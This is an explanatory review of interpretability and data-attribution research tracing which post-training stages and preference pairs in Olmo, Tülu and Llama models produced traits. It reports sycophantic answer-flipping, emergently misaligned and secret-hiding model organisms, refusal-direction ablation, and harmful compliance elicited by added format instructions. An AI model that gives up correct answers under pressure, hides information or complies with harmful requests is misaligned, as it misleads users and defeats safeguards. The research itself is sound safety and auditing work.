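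Minder and colleagues gave their activation results to an agent based on GPT-5, to avoid judging the results themselves, and had it work out what each model had learned. With these results and five prompts to both versions of the model, the agent identified the general objective in 91% of cases. An agent without the results identified it in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The two agents got most of the details right in 30% and 1% of cases, respectively.

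Fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about one subject can also leave a clearer average trace than the entire training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In another test, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat model with the developer's base version, so that the difference included all of Alibaba's or Meta's post-training. The agent did about as well as before. When they applied the method to chat training alone, it found little or nothing.

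### Overfitting, and diluting it

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can lower its error by expecting cake all the time. They tested this by taking the fine-tuned model's activation and replacing only its component along δ with the original model's:

h_new = h_fine-tuned + [(h_original − h_fine-tuned) · u] u

Here u is δ scaled to length 1. As expected, predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved for the Qwen and Llama models, so the constant bias toward cake had been making their predictions worse there. The Gemma model's predictions did not improve, possibly because fine-tuning had changed its activations so much that any replacement made its predictions somewhat worse.

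The remedy is to mix ordinary text into the training data. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about a made-up fact weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 web texts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the level for naming the general topic. With 80,000, steering with δ produced text hardly closer to the training documents than the models' normal output was.

Models trained on mixed data also learned the made-up fact less well. The drop was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace had already disappeared with 4,000 added texts. In Qwen3 1.7B, some topic words remained at every mixture. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of hiding the trace from the effect of teaching the model less.

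### A crosscoder for small changes

A crosscoder ought to find such changes too, but, as with the Gemma pair, concepts that the two models share take up most of its capacity. *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, changes the training objective to prevent this. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and adds a term that makes the remaining latents predict the difference between the models:

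extra loss = ‖(h_fine-tuned − h_original) − Σ f · (d_fine-tuned − d_original)‖²

The sum includes only the latents outside the shared group. The training text also includes answers to 200,000 general prompts, half written by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models process all of these answers, so text that reflects the new behaviour occurs often enough to influence the dictionary.

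The test set contains ten model organisms. Six are Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B models that became emergently misaligned after fine-tuning on medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Two are Llama models with false beliefs, one is a Gemma 2 9B trained to hide the word "gold", and one is a Qwen2.5 7B with a preference for cats. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering, and if the texts that most strongly activated that latent were consistent with the model's training.

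Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder that reserves shared latents but lacks the new loss succeeded on six, and the BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five (the study gives both numbers). To check for false alarms, the team ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All latents outside the shared group had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference.

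The comparison with the Activation Difference Lens is less clear. The two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false facts, and the lens did better on the preference for cats. But the lens's scores came from an agent that could question the models, and Delta-Crosscoder's came from a grader that only read its output, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Delta-Crosscoder also normally trains on some of the fine-tuning data, which outsiders don't have when only the weights are released. Training without that data on two kinds of organism gave similar latents.

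Steering the original model with these latents also induced the fine-tuned behaviour. For emergent misalignment, the team takes this as a sign that the ability was already present but inactive. But successful steering doesn't show that a trait predates the new data, because a vector learned from the fine-tuned model can bring its own content with it. With the cake model's vector, for example, the original Llama agreed that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a claim from the synthetic documents that it had previously rejected.

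### Are model organisms too easy to read?

Minder and colleagues regard their result as a warning about model organisms in general. Researchers often use such models as stand-ins for what a developer's post-training might do, but a developer's post-training covers many subjects and objectives in several stages, so it should leave weaker and more scattered traces. A method that identifies a cake-baking model from five tokens of unrelated text may find nothing in Gemma. Vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to a field with more varied data showed weaker traces than the model organisms, but those traces were still partly readable.

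The argument for keeping model organisms is that a diffing method can only be graded against a known answer, which the Gemma pair can't provide. Minder and colleagues still consider organisms promising for this purpose and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended trait.

Testing methods on known changes has a limit, however, because the ranking of methods can change with the kind of training. BatchTopK crosscoders miss the planted change in at least half of the Delta-Crosscoder organisms, yet they found over a hundred chat-only latents in Gemma, most of them genuine. The Activation Difference Lens works well on narrow training but hardly at all on chat training. A method's score on narrow organisms is therefore weak evidence of whether it will work on a developer's release. A fairer test would use post-training as long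 and varied as a developer's, with data and checkpoints that anyone can inspect, such as the training Ai2 published for Tülu 3 on top of Meta's Llama weights.

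## Sycophancy and other traits: finding the training stage responsible

To remove an unwanted trait, a developer has to know which stage of post-training produced it. Base and chat weights, such as the Gemma 2 pair, show only the total change from post-training. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, Ai2 published the weights after every stage, and in 2026 several researchers used these checkpoints to find which stage produced particular traits. One is sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disputes it.

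### One equation with three unknowns

Let m be any measurement on a model, such as the percentage of correct answers it gives up under pressure. For a model that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), the total change is:

m(instruct) − m(base) = Δ_SFT + Δ_DPO + Δ_RL

Each Δ is the value of m after a stage minus its value before. Researchers who have only the base and instruction-tuned weights know the left side. If it is 20 points, they can pick any two numbers a and b for the first two changes and set Δ_RL to 20 − a − b, so infinitely many histories fit. Three of them are:

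| Δ_SFT | Δ_DPO | Δ_RL | Total | Where the developer should look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | 0 | +20 | The example responses |
| −5 | +28 | −3 | +20 | The preference pairs |
| +2 | +1 | +17 | +20 | The reward |

Each additional checkpoint removes one unknown. The weights after SFT let researchers compute Δ_SFT and the sum of the other two changes, and the weights after DPO let them compute those two separately.

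Olmo 3 provides a real case of similar totals with different histories. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had the 7B checkpoints answer each prompt 16 times, turned the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and measured how far apart the vectors were. Averaged over 15 tasks, the changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity were:

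| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The intermediate checkpoints show that Think lost almost all of its diversity during SFT, while Instruct lost about a third of its diversity during DPO. From the first and last checkpoints alone, the two models look like they lost diversity in the same way.

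What looks like one training stage can also include several. Ai2 started Instruct's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so Instruct's −38 combines a 62-point fall during Think's SFT with a 24-point recovery during its own.

The effect of each training stage also depends on the stages before it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little diversity from Think because SFT had left little to remove. Δ_DPO thus measures DPO's effect on the particular model it started from. To show that the preference data caused a change, researchers have to repeat the stage with other data or from other weights, which they can do when the developer has published the data.

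### How Ai2 trained Olmo 3 and Tülu 3

The two pipelines use the same kinds of stages but start from different weights and use different data:

| | Olmo 3 7B Think | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Olmo 3 base | Think's SFT checkpoint | Meta's Llama 3.1 base |
| SFT | About 2.3 million reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | About 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, many from GPT models | Existing instruction datasets plus synthetic examples |
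| DPO | About 200,000 pairs | About 260,000 pairs | Pairs from a pool of models, rated by GPT-4o |
| RL | RLVR on about 105,000 prompts | RLVR | RLVR |

Ai2 also applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own OLMo 2 base models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes small adjustments, such as an attempt to leave out the multilingual examples.

The preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct has three parts. For 125,000 pairs, Ai2 used delta learning, in which a strong model (Qwen3-32B) writes every preferred response and a weak one (Qwen3-0.6B) writes every rejected response. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations.

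### Sycophancy in a base model and its instruction-tuned version

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that make it adopt a user's mistake. They took four-choice science questions that the model answered correctly by itself, added a wrong opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and kept the questions for which this changed the model's answer.

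In each layer, attention consists of parallel units called heads, 32 per layer in this model. Chen and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this moved the model back toward the correct answer:

effect = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

D is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer. If D is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and −1.3 after the patch, the patch recovers 0.7 of the 6-point drop, so the head's effect is about 0.12. An effect of 1 would mean that patching this head alone undid the opinion's influence.

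Two groups of attention heads had large effects. Heads before layer 17 carry the user's opinion to the last token of the prompt. Later heads retrieve the answer, whether or not the user has stated an opinion. Patching the four strongest early heads together lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on Meta's base model:

| Heads | Shared among the ten strongest | Mean effect in base | Mean effect in Instruct |
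|---|---|---|---|
| Early, carrying the opinion | 7 of 10 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Late, retrieving the answer | 9 of 10 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

They conclude that post-training amplified the heads that carry the opinion rather than creating the mechanism from scratch, and that it left answer retrieval almost unchanged.

The doubling in the first row is somewhat uncertain because Chen and colleagues averaged over the heads that are strongest in Instruct, which favours Instruct. But their regression over all early heads, which avoids this selection bias, also points to amplification. Its slope is 1.33 and the correlation is 0.68, so the effects vary about twice as much in Instruct as in the base model (1.33 / 0.68 ≈ 1.96).

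The prompts could also contribute. The base model has no chat format, so it received plain text, while Instruct kept its chat format. For both models, the researchers replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", because "I" has no fixed referent for a base model.

With this pair of models, a researcher can tell that the mechanism arose before Meta's post-training and was amplified during it, but not which stage amplified it, or whether one stage weakened the heads and a later one strengthened them again.

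### Sycophancy through the stages of Olmo 3

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tracks sycophancy across checkpoints. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the user then disputes the answer, for example with "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changes to a wrong one, averaged over 11 such challenges. The study used 1,000 questions that all 49 models answered correctly at first, so the questions are fairly easy.

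In an appendix, Blank and colleagues also report six challenges in which the user names a particular wrong answer:

| Model | User only disputes the answer | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B after RLVR | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
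| Tülu 3 8B after RLVR | 5.3% | 65.7% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.9% | 75.0% |

In Olmo 3, the rate for plain disagreement more than doubles during DPO and stays at that level through RLVR. Blank and colleagues did not test the base model, so SFT's contribution is unknown.

The result is different in the last column, where the user names a wrong answer. Olmo 3 gives in almost every time after SFT, so DPO can hardly increase the rate. Blank and colleagues write that these extra challenges don't affect their findings because the order of the models stays mostly the same. This is reasonable for comparing models, but not for identifying the training stage when the behaviour appeared. DPO made Olmo 3 more likely to yield to unspecific pressure, but the model had already learned to accept a named answer before DPO.

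Chen and colleagues found that the heads that respond to a named answer are mostly different from those that respond to a question like "Are you sure?", with only four of the ten strongest early heads in common. Their comparison with the base model covers only named answers, but the rise during DPO occurs only when no answer is named. So although each study is convincing on its own, together they don't show that DPO amplifies the heads that respond to a named answer.

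### Which preference pairs raised the rate

Because Ai2 published the preference data, Blank and colleagues could repeat the DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint with parts of it:

| Preference data | Sycophancy rate after DPO |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5% |
| All pairs | 31.6% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| Delta-learning pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

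The delta-learning pairs account for most of the increase. Reversing the labels also damaged the model, which gave no readable answer to 21% of the questions in the full benchmark, so the 0.6% may partly reflect that damage.

Blank and colleagues explain the effect by what DPO rewards. If one model, C, writes all the preferred responses and another, R, writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is ln(p_C / p_R), the logarithm of how much more likely C is than R to write a given response. The trained model therefore learns the differences between C and R, including those nobody intended. Qwen3-32B gives in to 13.6% of challenges, more than 20 times the 0.6% rate of Qwen3-0.6B. Olmo 3 ended up far more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B.

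To test this, they trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the results. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B gives in to 44.9% of challenges and Llama 3.2 1B to 24.2%. Training Olmo to prefer the 8B model's responses raised its rate only to 22.2%, because the ratio between the two writers' rates is below 2.

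For one pair of models used to write the responses, the sycophancy rate moved in the opposite direction than expected. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B (5.3% and 6.7%), but preferring its responses raised the rate to 24.5%, while preferring Qwen3-4B's lowered it to 6.6%. Other differences between a larger and a smaller model, such as response quality, probably matter too.

Two further results support the idea that the contrast between preferred and rejected responses causes the increase. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the rate only to 21.3%, while six other methods that learn from both kinds of response raised it at least as much as DPO did. The responses look harmless, and the team could not trace the effect to a small set of examples.

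### One Llama base, two kinds of post-training

Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same base weights, but the final Tülu model gives in to 5.3% of unspecific challenges and Meta's to 44.9%. Because the two models share their pretraining, the gap of about 40 points must come from how Ai2 and Meta trained them afterwards. Outsiders can learn this much even though Meta has published neither its pretraining nor its post-training data.

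The individual steps are also visible for Tülu 3, where DPO lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues reran DPO from Tülu's SFT checkpoint with Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, the rate rose to 28.6%. With Tülu's own prompts and new delta-learning responses from the two Qwen models, it rose to 27.0%. So the preference data determined the direction of the change, and the same data had a similar effect on two unrelated base models.

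This is strong evidence about delta-learning pairs but no evidence about DPO in general. It also doesn't show which training stage made Meta's Instruct model sycophantic. Meta's preference training may have raised the sycophancy rate, as in Olmo 3, or lowered it from an even higher level, as in Tülu 3.

Du and colleagues also ran their refusal-direction experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They used both Tülu 3 and Meta's model but treated them as successive stages, describing the Tülu 3 SFT model as "intermediate" between Meta's base and Instruct versions. The SFT model is an intermediate step toward the final Tülu 3 model, but Meta's Instruct model was not trained from it.

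Du and colleagues found that the base model's refusal direction made Tülu's SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests but barely affected Meta's Instruct model. If the two models were successive stages of the same training run, this would mean that the direction still works after SFT and that preference training then replaces it. But Ai2 and Meta used different fine-tuning data, and Meta's model might have stopped responding to the direction during its own supervised stage. Du and colleagues could have tested the idea on Tülu's DPO and RLVR checkpoints, but they did not include them.

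Their data do allow a comparison of two recipes on one base. Removing the refusal direction of Meta's Instruct model from that model lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%. Removing the direction computed from Tülu's SFT model instead lowered them to 36%, and removing the base model's direction lowered them only to 95%. The two organisations therefore arrived at partly interchangeable refusal directions from the same weights, and neither inherited its direction unchanged from the base model.

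### A bias toward harmless options

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, dated a stranger trait. The prompt is a message in which a user describes a harmless and a harmful task, announces that a coin flip will decide between them, and breaks off just before giving the result. The model predicts the next word. A model that treats the coin as fair gives "heads" and "tails" equal probability, and the bias is:

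bias = P(result that selects the harmless task) − P(result that selects the harmful task)

Nguyen averaged this over 400 prompts, swapping the task order and the coin sides so that any preference for the word "heads" would cancel out. The base models of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 had a bias close to zero, while most of the instruction-tuned versions had a positive bias that tended to grow with model size. Comparing these weight-only pairs was enough to link the bias to post-training. This is surprising because post-training normally teaches the model to predict only the assistant's words, and in this test it predicts the user's.

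To find the stage responsible, Nguyen used the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models. In the Instruct pipeline, the bias was +0.10 in the base model, about the same after SFT, and +0.40 after DPO, which corresponds to probabilities of 70% and 30%. RLVR left the bias unchanged, but raised it further when Nguyen put the prompt in the chat format. In the Think pipeline, which also uses SFT, DPO and RLVR, the bias stayed near the base value throughout.

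Nguyen attributes this to the preference data. The Instruct data ranks chat responses and so teaches the model how an assistant should behave, while the Think data ranks reasoning. This explanation is plausible but untested. Karouzos and colleagues report that the two datasets for the 7-billion-parameter models draw on the same pool of prompts, but that the Instruct version turns reasoning off and adds GPT-judged pairs and longer conversations. Any of these differences, or the different supervised stages, could be responsible. Retraining on parts of the data, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy, would narrow down the cause.

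Nguyen also applied the logit lens to each layer and found changes that aren't visible in the output. In the base model, the bias reached +0.31 about nine tenths of the way through the network before the last layers reduced it to +0.10. SFT erased most of this inner bias, and DPO then built a stronger one that peaked at about +0.60. Someone with only the base and final weights would see a larger bias in the final model and would probably conclude that training had amplified the original one. Llama's opinion heads could have a similar history, but Meta's two sets of weights aren't enough to tell.

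Nguyen cites two further studies of Olmo's 32B pipeline that point to DPO. One found that during DPO the model begins to detect concepts researchers inserted into its activations, and the other that it begins to recognise its own writing outside the assistant's part of a conversation. All three traits were found in models from the same developer, so they are weak evidence that DPO has these effects elsewhere.

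### Brands and sauces

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compares the brands that models name with the brands they recommend. Most of the 102 models answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but when they first recommend some brands and then pick one, they most often pick Brooks. The named and picked brands differ in 26 of 42 product categories.

To find out when models acquire these preferences, Parikh gave every checkpoint of three Ai2 pipelines the same short lists of brands and measured the probability that the model would pick the recommended brand over the best-known one:

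| Pipeline | Base | SFT | Change during DPO (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (+16 to +33) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (+6 to +16) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (+7 to +25) |

RL left the preferences roughly where DPO had put them. The base models already associated the recommended brands with advice. Tülu's base model, Meta's Llama, continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10.

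The shift also occurs outside brands. When Parikh asked Olmo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5% in the base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. SFT accounts for 22 points of the 62-point rise in pesto, and DPO accounts for the other 40.

The stage that appears responsible also depends on how one measures the preference. The percentages above are probabilities that Parikh read from the model. When he let Olmo 3 7B write its choice instead, it picked the recommended brand in 34% of cases after SFT, 36% after DPO and 42% after RL. By that measure, the change happens mostly during RL. In the other two pipelines, the two measures roughly agree that it happens during DPO.

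In 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3, Parikh found only three preferred responses and one rejected response that recommend a favoured brand. He suspects that the model picks up the brand preferences of whichever model judges the responses. For Tülu 3, DPO moved the choices 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends, with an interval from 2 to 14, but he had to use the current GPT-4o rather than the 2024 version that rated Tülu's data. A similar test of Qwen3-32B's influence on the two Olmo pipelines gave −4 and +3 points, and both intervals include zero.

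### Where the trail ends

The preference pairs for Olmo 3 are public, but Qwen3-32B, a weight-only model whose training data is unknown, wrote almost half of the preferred responses for the 7B Instruct model. The supervised data for Olmo 3 Think comes from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which are also weight-only models. Researchers can still read every response, and they can replace the model that wrote them and retrain. Blank and colleagues did so and showed that Olmo 3 becomes more sycophantic when Qwen3-32B writes the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B writes the rejected ones.

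It is unclear why Qwen3-32B gives in to users so much more often than Qwen3-0.6B. The cause may be Alibaba's pretraining text, its preference data or the larger model's greater ability. Alibaba hasn't released a base version of Qwen3-32B, so outsiders can't measure even the total change during its post-training.

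## OLMo preference training: tracing behaviour to individual examples

Retraining Olmo 3 on parts of its preference data showed that the 125,000 delta-learning pairs made it more sycophantic. To find which pairs matter, a researcher could in principle leave out one at a time and retrain. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, call this leave-one-out retraining and describe it as the standard measure of an example's importance. Doing this for every pair would take 125,000 training runs, so data attribution methods estimate the result instead. These methods all need the examples themselves, which Ai2 has published and most developers have not.

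### Influence functions

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, according to the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, when statisticians wanted to know whether single data points had an outsized effect on their results. Applied to a language model, they estimate how much a behaviour would change if one training example z counted slightly more:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

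- θ stands for the model's weights.
- f(θ) is the behaviour, expressed as a number that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the log-probability of a certain answer. Its gradient, ∇f(θ), lists how much f would change if each weight increased a little.
- L(z, θ) is the model's loss (its prediction error) on the example z. Its gradient, ∇L(z, θ), shows how z pulls on each weight during training. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against this gradient.
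- H, the Hessian, is a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how firmly the rest of the data holds the weights in place. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated movement smaller where a small change would raise the loss a lot.

Suppose a model has a single weight, with ∇L(z, θ) = −2, H = 4 and ∇f(θ) = 3. If z counts slightly more in training, by ε, the weight moves by ε · 2/4 = 0.5ε and f rises by 3 · 0.5ε = 1.5ε, so the influence is 1.5. If the rest of the data constrained the weight more tightly, with H = 40, the influence would be 0.15.

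For a model with seven billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries, so nobody can compute its inverse exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks, so for a language model the result is closer to the effect of a small nudge to the finished weights than to that of retraining from scratch. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also divides each score by the size of the example's gradient, because otherwise sentences with large gradients dominate the ranking.

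Anyone with the weights can compute ∇f(θ). The Hessian is an average over the training data, but a similar public corpus might be a usable substitute. ∇L(z, θ) has no substitute, because computing it requires the text of z. A researcher can compute a score for a text of her own, such as a MinervaMath problem. That score estimates the effect the problem would have if it were in Qwen2.5-Math's training data, but it is not evidence that Alibaba included it.

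### An example from pretraining data

Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, is public, so researchers can compute all three terms for it. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used the corpus to study which kinds of text help Olmo 3 7B answer questions about people's feelings and intentions. They point out that weight-only models are unsuitable for this kind of study.

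The deduplicated corpus has 1.26 billion documents. Matlin and colleagues sampled about 5.68 million of them, evenly across 576 categories, each a combination of a topic (such as literature) and a format (such as a question-and-answer forum). They compressed each document's gradient and compared it with the model's gradients on four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of social science and STEM. Scores for single documents are noisy, so they averaged the scores by category.

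According to the summary in Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), SocialIQA depended unusually heavily on literature, texts about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. The other three benchmarks depended more on technical documentation and science writing, so knowledge of social science looked more like STEM than like social reasoning.

Two choices in the method affect how far to trust this map. The document gradients come from the base model, but the benchmark gradients come from the Instruct version, which follows the question format better. The comparison is therefore reliable only if post-training changed little that matters here. The categories cover only web pages and PDFs, about 87% of the documents. They leave out the collections of code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles, which probably matter a lot for the STEM benchmarks.

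Matlin and colleagues call the scores associational and tested some of them by unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget chosen documents. The base model's SocialIQA score fell further when it unlearned the most influential literature documents than when it unlearned random literature documents. The finished model therefore relies more on the highly ranked documents than on others. A model pretrained without these documents might still learn the same skill from other texts, and testing that would require pretraining one.

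### Ranking preference pairs by their activations

Computing gradients for several hundred thousand preference pairs takes a lot of time, and Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, propose comparing activations instead. They need the checkpoint before DPO, the checkpoint after it, and the preference data. For a prompt p that the two checkpoints answer differently, they compute:

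v_behaviour = mean activation(p, answer after DPO) − mean activation(p, answer before DPO)

For each training pair d, they compute the same kind of difference from its two responses:

v_d = mean activation(prompt, preferred response) − mean activation(prompt, rejected response)

Each mean is taken over the response's tokens at one layer. The model before DPO processes all four texts, so both vectors are in the same space. A pair's score is the cosine similarity of v_d and v_behaviour. For example, if v_behaviour is (3, 4), a pair with v_d = (4, 3) scores 0.96 and probably pushed the model toward the new behaviour. A pair with v_d = (4, −3) scores 0 and is irrelevant, and a pair with v_d = (−3, −4) scores −1 and pushed against the behaviour.

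They used this method on OLMo 2 7B, whose preference data consists of 378,341 pairs. Ai2 had collected responses from 20 language models, used GPT-4o to grade them, and paired the best response to each prompt with another chosen at random.

The researchers first looked for changes in behaviour without deciding in advance which ones to look for. They compared random user prompts with random training pairs and grouped those with similar scores. Some groups revealed harmless changes. After DPO, the model used bold type about six times as often, and its replies to short greetings grew from about 20 to 34 tokens. In another group, the model complied with harmful requests that it had refused before DPO. The groups reappeared in eight further random samples, but a person still has to read each group to see what its examples have in common.

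Xiao and Aranguri then studied one form of this safety regression in detail. The DPO model usually refuses a harmful request, but sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction about format or length. They collected 100 answers to each of 120 such prompts. Almost none of the SFT checkpoint's answers were harmful, compared with 7.6% of the DPO checkpoint's and 25% of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2's. Safety tests usually present harmful requests without extra instructions, so they would miss this behaviour.

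Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs using v_behaviour averaged over 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response typically complies with an offensive request and the rejected one refuses. The top five in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the web version of the study, involve requests for crude or sexual comic fiction and for mockery of public figures. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred response refuses, in one case declining a harmless request for sarcastic criticism of a children's programme. The ranking therefore seems to separate compliance from refusal more than harmful content from harmless.

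### Testing the ranking by retraining

Because Ai2 published the SFT checkpoint and the training code, Xiao and Aranguri could change the data and run DPO again. They either removed the highest-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, so that the refusal became the preferred response. They compared their ranking with a random one and two others. LESS is a method that compares gradients and leaves out the Hessian, and the judge is a language model that rates how much more toxic the preferred response is than the rejected one. The table gives the share of harmful answers after retraining, which was 7.6% with the original data:

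| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Activations | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Language-model judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the activation-based method ranked highest (8% of the data) lowered the rate of the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels lowered it by 78%. Removing 30,000 random pairs made little difference. This is good evidence that the top-ranked pairs helped cause the behaviour, and outsiders can't get this kind of evidence for Llama or Gemma.

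The table gives weaker support for the activation-based method itself. The judge, which only reads the text, lowered the rate to 3.5% with 3,000 pairs, while the activation method needed 30,000 pairs to get clearly below that. Swapping 12,000 labels chosen by activation lowered the rate only to 6.3%, while swapping random labels lowered it to 5.2%. Random removals gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, so small differences in the table may be chance.

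Scoring all pairs with this method took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. These figures don't include the work of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri had a model write 8,000 prompts and collected 100 answers per prompt from each checkpoint, both with and without the added instruction, for a total of 3.2 million answers that the judge doesn't need.

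Removing pairs did not reduce the model's scores in mathematics or instruction following, but swapping 30,000 labels lowered its GSM8K score from 72.5% to about 68%.

Xiao and Aranguri also asked which of the 20 models had written the suspect responses. In one version of the ranking, two versions of InternLM 2.5, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B were the most overrepresented. Removing every pair with a response from any of these four lowered the harmful rate to 1.2%, the best result in the study. But the four models wrote about 92,600 of the preferred responses, so this removed at least a quarter of the dataset. Without a run that drops four random models, it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing these four.

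Xiao and Aranguri later applied the grouping method to Olmo 3 7B and found a group of harmful role-play requests that the model seemed to accept only after DPO. When they ran the group's prompts 50 times through each checkpoint, the SFT model gave harmful answers in 39.3% of cases and the DPO model in 70.0%. So DPO strengthened an existing weakness. The prompts were in the group because the two checkpoints had answered them differently, so the gap is probably smaller for role-play requests in general. The researchers did not retrain Olmo 3 without the matching pairs, so they identified the training stage but did not confirm which examples were responsible.

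### Predicting what preference data will teach

Attribution starts from an observed behaviour. Predictive data debugging, which Goodfire presented in June 2026, starts from the data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Anatomy of Post-Training* on Dolci, the set of about 260,000 pairs used in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference training.

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model on Dolci's supervised data and trained an SAE on its activations. They then ran both responses of every preference pair through the model. For a single latent, the calculation is roughly:

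u = (1 if the latent is active in the preferred response, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is active in the rejected response, otherwise 0)

Δ = mean(u | pairs in a group) − mean(u | all other pairs)

In practice, the researchers average u over sets of related latents. The groups contain pairs with similar subject matter, regardless of which response it appears in. Grouping pairs by which response contains a refusal, for example, would build a preference into each group.

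Suppose a latent represents refusal, and a group consists of requests for fiction about dangerous subjects. If the latent is active only in the preferred response in 5% of these pairs and only in the rejected response in 45%, the mean of u is −0.40. If the mean in the other pairs is −0.02, Δ is −0.38, so DPO is predicted to make the model refuse such requests less. Subtracting the mean of the other pairs is necessary because preferred responses tend to be longer and so activate more latents of every kind.

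Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and measured how the latents had changed in the model's own answers. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between sets of latents (R² = 0.9). A version that predicts how answers change for one type of prompt explained 58%. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci itself, so they show that the method can predict what the model learns on similar prompts, but not how that learning affects its answers to unrelated ones.

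One prediction was that Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, because many of its preferred responses comply with unsafe requests. After DPO, the models refused fewer harmful requests. This happened in both Olmo 3 and Llama, which were pretrained differently, so the cause is probably the preference data rather than something particular to one base model. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* used Tülu 3's preference data for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and found a similar loss of safety.

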